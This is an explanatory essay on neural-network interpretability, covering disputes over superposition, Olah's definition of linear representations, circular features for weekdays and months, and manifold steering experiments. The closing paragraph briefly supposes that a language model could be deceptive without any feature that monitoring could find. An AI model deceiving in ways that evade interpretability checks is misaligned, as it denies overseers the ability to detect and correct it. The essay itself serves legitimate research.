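Two months later Cammarata disputed the evidence that had persuaded him and much of the field that superposition was common. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They presented it in *Zoom In* (2020) as a case of superposition, in which the network had stored the car feature where it would cause little interference and later neurons would read it back out. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print.

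雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of Cammarata's essay, reports that the "dog" neurons in fact detect symmetrical-looking objects that face the viewer, and that the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects V shapes. In the terms of Olah's 2023 essay, Cammarata has reclassified the car circuit from superposition to composition. "Car" and "facing the viewer" are features that each have meaning on their own, and a car seen from the front has both.

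Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer were easily interpretable. When he trained smaller versions, the neurons became coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car, but they did not start to respond to unrelated subjects. In a more extreme test that 雷峰网 describes, he cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10, and a single neuron replaced ten curve detectors for different angles.

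The retraining is strong evidence about the last layer, because the tangle disappeared even though the network had no more room than before. The test with 10 neurons is weaker evidence. In *Toy Models*, networks stored extra features in overlapping directions only when the features were sparse, and curves appear somewhere in nearly every photograph. A network that is short of room might therefore merge or drop curve features under either theory, so rare features would be a better test.

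Cammarata attributes most of the remaining tangle to recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate "poles". They estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

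Recursive generalization explains how a neuron acquired several meanings, but the neuron is still ambiguous. A later layer can't distinguish "iy" from "do it yourself" using this neuron alone. Since enough intermediate steps could connect almost any two things, the explanation is convincing only where someone has observed how the neuron developed. Cammarata reports that it held in every case he examined.

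### Replies, and what survives

Several researchers were unpersuaded. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's main claim, since every neuron could be readable even if the network as a whole is not understood. Cammarata conceded that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. All of these reactions came before Goodfire's technical paper in November.

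inneratom-ai made a narrower objection. In two models that divide their neurons into experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert a sorted set of tokens in the first place. This doesn't affect the estimates for Qwen3-32B, which has no experts, but inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure as well. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures.

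If Cammarata is right, most of Olah's 2023 essay still holds. The classification of the codes, the two impossibility arguments and the pattern counts are mathematical, so they don't depend on what real networks do. Networks would rely more on composition, and less on superposition among neurons, than Olah's group had assumed. The dark-matter estimate would have less support, because a network that responds to limited capacity with coarser neurons may never form a feature for each coffee shop.

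Superposition could still be common elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons, arguing that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise and that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron had exactly one meaning, their output vectors could not all be at right angles, so unrelated ones would have to overlap unless a great many neurons wrote the same thing. Anyone reading the residual stream to monitor what a model is "thinking" would still have to separate those overlapping directions.

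## The 2024 note: what makes a representation linear

Separating overlapping directions makes sense only if features have directions. Olah returned to that assumption in *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, a note in Anthropic's July 2024 updates. He wrote it because *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, by Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), made him think that his group's own writing had been unclear. The *Toy Models* formula, a sum of feature values times fixed directions, had combined the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah now kept only the second claim.

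Olah defined a linear representation by two conditions, composition as addition and intensity as scaling. When two features are present together, the network adds their vectors. When a feature is present more strongly, its vector is longer but points in the same direction. Olah also considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise, but he wasn't sure how to formalise this or whether it belonged in the definition.

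If networks turned out to break these conditions, he wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board", and even how to think about weights would become an open question again. To see why, suppose one feature contributes 3 to the weighted sum that a unit in the next layer computes, and another contributes 2. If both conditions hold, the two together contribute 5, and the first at double strength contributes 6. Ten numbers are then enough to describe how the unit's total depends on ten features, even though those features have 1,024 on-off combinations. If the network represented combinations in some other way, a reader might have to examine all 1,024 and would again face the curse of dimensionality.

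A two-dimensional feature is a much smaller problem, because the reader just needs two numbers for it instead of one. Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt to such features with little change, and thought it might even get easier.

### Seven days on a circle

The definition allows multidimensional features but restricts their shape. Because length represents intensity, a change in meaning requires a change in direction. Each point on the feature's curve therefore lies on what Olah called a ray, a half-line starting at zero along which the intensity varies but the meaning stays the same.

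The days of the week can be represented as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, each marking noon on its day. Monday is (1, 0) and Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78), so the dot product of neighbouring days is 0.62. Mixing days gives the following vectors.

| Mixture | Length | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Half Monday, half Tuesday | 0.90 | midnight between Monday and Tuesday |
| Half Monday, half Thursday | 0.22 | midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday |
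| One seventh of each day | 0 | nowhere |

A network that can't determine whether a text is about Monday or Tuesday might represent the uncertainty by adding half of each day's vector. The result has the same direction as the vector for the midnight between them. Its length of 0.90 doesn't distinguish uncertainty from midnight, because midnight at slightly lower intensity could have the same length. Adding half of Monday and half of Thursday is worse, since the result is a faint signal for a time that the text doesn't suggest.

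This matters for a question Olah left open, which is what distinguishes a multidimensional feature from a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. He thought one could probably describe any multidimensional feature as such a collection, but that continuity would favour treating it as a single feature. For example, he would count it as some evidence if a network placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. It can't be strong evidence, though, because separate Tuesday and Wednesday features that were both half on would give a vector in the same place.

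The circle also shows why Olah thought linear readability might need its own condition. A linear readout along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday but also 0.62 for Tuesday. Well-separated one-dimensional features don't have this problem.

### Circles in real language models

Engels and colleagues wanted to find features that can't be broken down into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of place names might be independent, and breeds of dog might each have their own axis and never occur together. A circle doesn't split in either way. A point's horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to at most two values, so the two are far from independent, and both are usually non-zero.

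Their search began with the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned. The sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from rebuilding a circle from two directions at right angles, because almost every point would need both. The autoencoder tends instead to learn many directions around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they found circles of weekdays and months.

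In the final version of the paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) add a detail that fits Olah's definition well. The direction in which the points vary most usually corresponds to intensity, which shows up as the circle's radius, so they suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone. The circle would form such a cone if all its points shrank towards zero as the intensity fell.

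Irreducibility was a matter of degree. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions, the groups for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score. The researchers didn't know why they found so few interpretable examples. There may not be many, or most may have more than two dimensions.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 had the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the starting day or month to a different point on its circle and set the rest of the layer's activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer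 did. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using a circle fitted directly to the weekday prompts raised the new answer's score to an average of 2.58 above the old one's, and using the autoencoder's circle raised it to 2.01 above. When the researchers applied the same circles at layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect, while the autoencoder's still gave a lead of 2.32.

They also ran a test much like Olah's. In Mistral 7B, the point for "very early on Tuesday" lay towards Monday and the point for "very late on Tuesday" lay towards Wednesday. This shows that the model can place times between the days, although a mixture of separate day features would move the points the same way.

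The authors don't say outright why they changed the title. In a footnote, they say that the first version started a discussion about the difference between non-linear and multidimensional features, and that they agree with the outcome. The weekday circle is "linear" in that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but "non-linear" in that this subspace has more than one dimension. They say the title uses "linear" in the narrower, one-dimensional sense.

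Their abstract calls the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, which now looks too strong. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway around the circle of months. It combines the two inputs at layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

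Both sets of experiments can be right. Engels and colleagues changed which month the model started from, which should change the answer however the model then does the addition. Llama also uses circles to add, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and it uses the same ones for weekdays, months, hours and ordinary sums. So Llama does compute with multidimensional features, but they differ from those a person would guess from the circle of months.

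### What probes and steering test

Much of the older evidence for linear representations came from linear probes and from experiments in which researchers added a vector to change a model's behaviour. Olah asked whether this evidence still counted if features could have several dimensions, using an exchange about the board game Othello as his example. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves and found that it represented the state of the board. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece did poorly, but non-linear ones worked. Neel Nanda then showed that linear probes work when trained to detect whether the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is.

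The colour of a piece depends on both ownership and turn, because the mover's pieces are black on black's turn and white on white's. A linear reader can't compute colour from the two separately, for the same reason that it can't select black circles and white triangles from a compositional code. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* called the exchange perhaps the strongest evidence yet for linear representations, because the hypothesis's prediction contradicted the evidence at the time and later proved correct.

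Olah argued in 2024 that such results support mathematical linearity but do not settle how many dimensions a feature has. Even if weekdays form a circle, Tuesday has its own ray, so a probe for "Tuesday" still finds a direction. This seems right, and it means a successful probe is weak evidence about the shape of the whole feature.

### Why curves bend through extra dimensions

Networks often represent a simple quantity with more dimensions than it needs. In their "Feature Manifold Toy Model", part of the May 2023 updates, Olah and Josh Batson started from the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Two neurons, for the sine and cosine of the angle, could represent a curve's orientation, but the network uses about ten neurons that each cover a range of angles. To find out why, they trained a *Toy Models* network on a large number of features spaced evenly around a circle. Each input had a random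 angle and activated the features within a distance set by a length scale. At a scale of 1, features up to 90 degrees away responded, and at a scale of one third, only those within 30 degrees. As they varied the scale, Olah and Batson saw the network break up the continuous circle into separate units, which they called emergent discretization. They wondered whether this was what people meant by "features", but warned that at the smallest scales it might just be a failure of training.

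Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a similar structure in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and Olah is a co-author. It examines how the model predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these vectors. Swapping in the vector for a different count within those six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

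Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. The first is that if 150 counts lay along one ray with enough space between neighbours, the largest vectors would have to be far longer than the smallest, and transformers rescale their activations in ways that undo such differences. A curve keeps the points apart at similar lengths. The second is that a curve can be rotated. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. If the width is 50, for example, the match might be best at a count of 47, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near. On a single line, a linear operation can only stretch or shift the values, so it can't produce a match at a particular gap.

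The results are also relevant to Olah's question about collections of features. An autoencoder-like method produced ten features for the character count, each covering a range of counts, usually with two active at a time. Interpolating between them reproduces the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near the feature directions. Gurnee and colleagues accept both the features and the curve as descriptions, but prefer the curve where they can work it out, because it replaces many small pieces and interactions with one object. However, they could draw this curve only because they already knew the quantity was a character count. For concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale, researchers may have only the discrete features.

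Olah had suspected in 2024 that networks might embed curves in complicated ways to get the distances between points right, so that what looks like noise in the smaller dimensions might be essential. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, developed this into a theory. They write an activation vector as

ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

where ρ is a feature's intensity and v is a vector of length 1 that can point in different directions as the feature's value changes. If each v is fixed, this is the *Toy Models* formula. They then assume that values correspond one-to-one and continuously to directions, and that for nearby values the similarity of two directions depends only on how far apart the values are. From this they prove that distance measured along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. On the weekday circle,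 the arc from Monday to Thursday is three times as long as the arc from Monday to Tuesday, while the straight line is only 2.2 times as long.

In embeddings of calendar dates from an OpenAI model, distance along the curve matched distance in the year with a correlation of 0.97. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. The fit rose to 0.99 when the researchers measured distance by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909. Such spacing is plausible for a model trained mostly on recent text, but the researchers chose the scale after the simple one had failed, so the result supports the theory less than a successful prediction would. They also found that the weekday and month circles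 in Mistral 7B weave through a third dimension that the usual flat plots hide, as Olah's remark about noise would suggest.

In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published four posts arguing that researchers should study such curves directly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports the main steering experiment, which moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B from one weekday to another, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order, while along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent and sometimes went to words unrelated to the task. For weekdays, the total deviation from the model's normal outputs was 0.93 for straight lines and 0.34 for the curve.

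On a flat circle, even a straight path from Monday to Thursday would pass through the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday, though faintly. The model skipped days, which suggests that its curve bends through further dimensions. This is consistent with Olah's conditions, which never implied that a straight line between two values of one feature would pass through sensible values. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* acknowledges in a footnote that some definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry, but uses the word for models in which each concept has a single direction.

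Another of the posts, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, reports that autoencoder directions usually cover overlapping stretches of a curve. On a temperature curve, for instance, one direction responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Someone who reads the directions' labels one at a time would miss the scale that connects them.

### When length is not intensity

The clearest violation of Olah's conditions comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks learned to give each position its own order of magnitude. In a simplified example, each token is a digit, and the network multiplies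 the first by 1 and the second by 0.1. It stores 3 followed by 7 as 3.7, and 7 followed by 3 as 7.3. To read the second token, a later step has to identify the first and subtract it, which a linear function can't do.

Addition still holds in this code, since the state is a sum, but scaling fails. Making a token's vector ten times longer moves the token to a different position instead of making it more intense. In networks with 64 neurons, replacing a token by editing a separate linear subspace for its position never worked, while edits that used a scale for each position worked 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 neurons, the linear edits always worked.

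So not every network represents intensity as scaling, and a shortage of space may lead a network to use another scheme. It's much less clear that this happens in large language models. The rescaling that Gurnee and colleagues describe makes length an unreliable way for a transformer to store information, and the recurrent networks used linear codes once they had enough space. The concern is more pressing for newer recurrent designs that might replace transformers, which Csordás and colleagues were partly interested in.

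They presented their result as a counterexample to a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and credited the distinction between strong and weak forms to Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, who wrote the 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak form is that networks encode some concepts linearly, and success at finding features supports only this form. The strong form is that networks encode all concepts linearly, so that linear features are enough to explain everything the network does.

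The strong form could fail even if every activation vector were a sum of features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to a rival's designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the program's moves, but no part of the program contained that rule; the habit came from everything else the program did. A language model might be cautious or deceptive in the same way, without a feature for either. Llama's months are a milder example. Researchers had found the circle and shown that moving a point on it changed the answer, but they had to follow the computation from layer to layer to learn that the model was adding 8 and 6.
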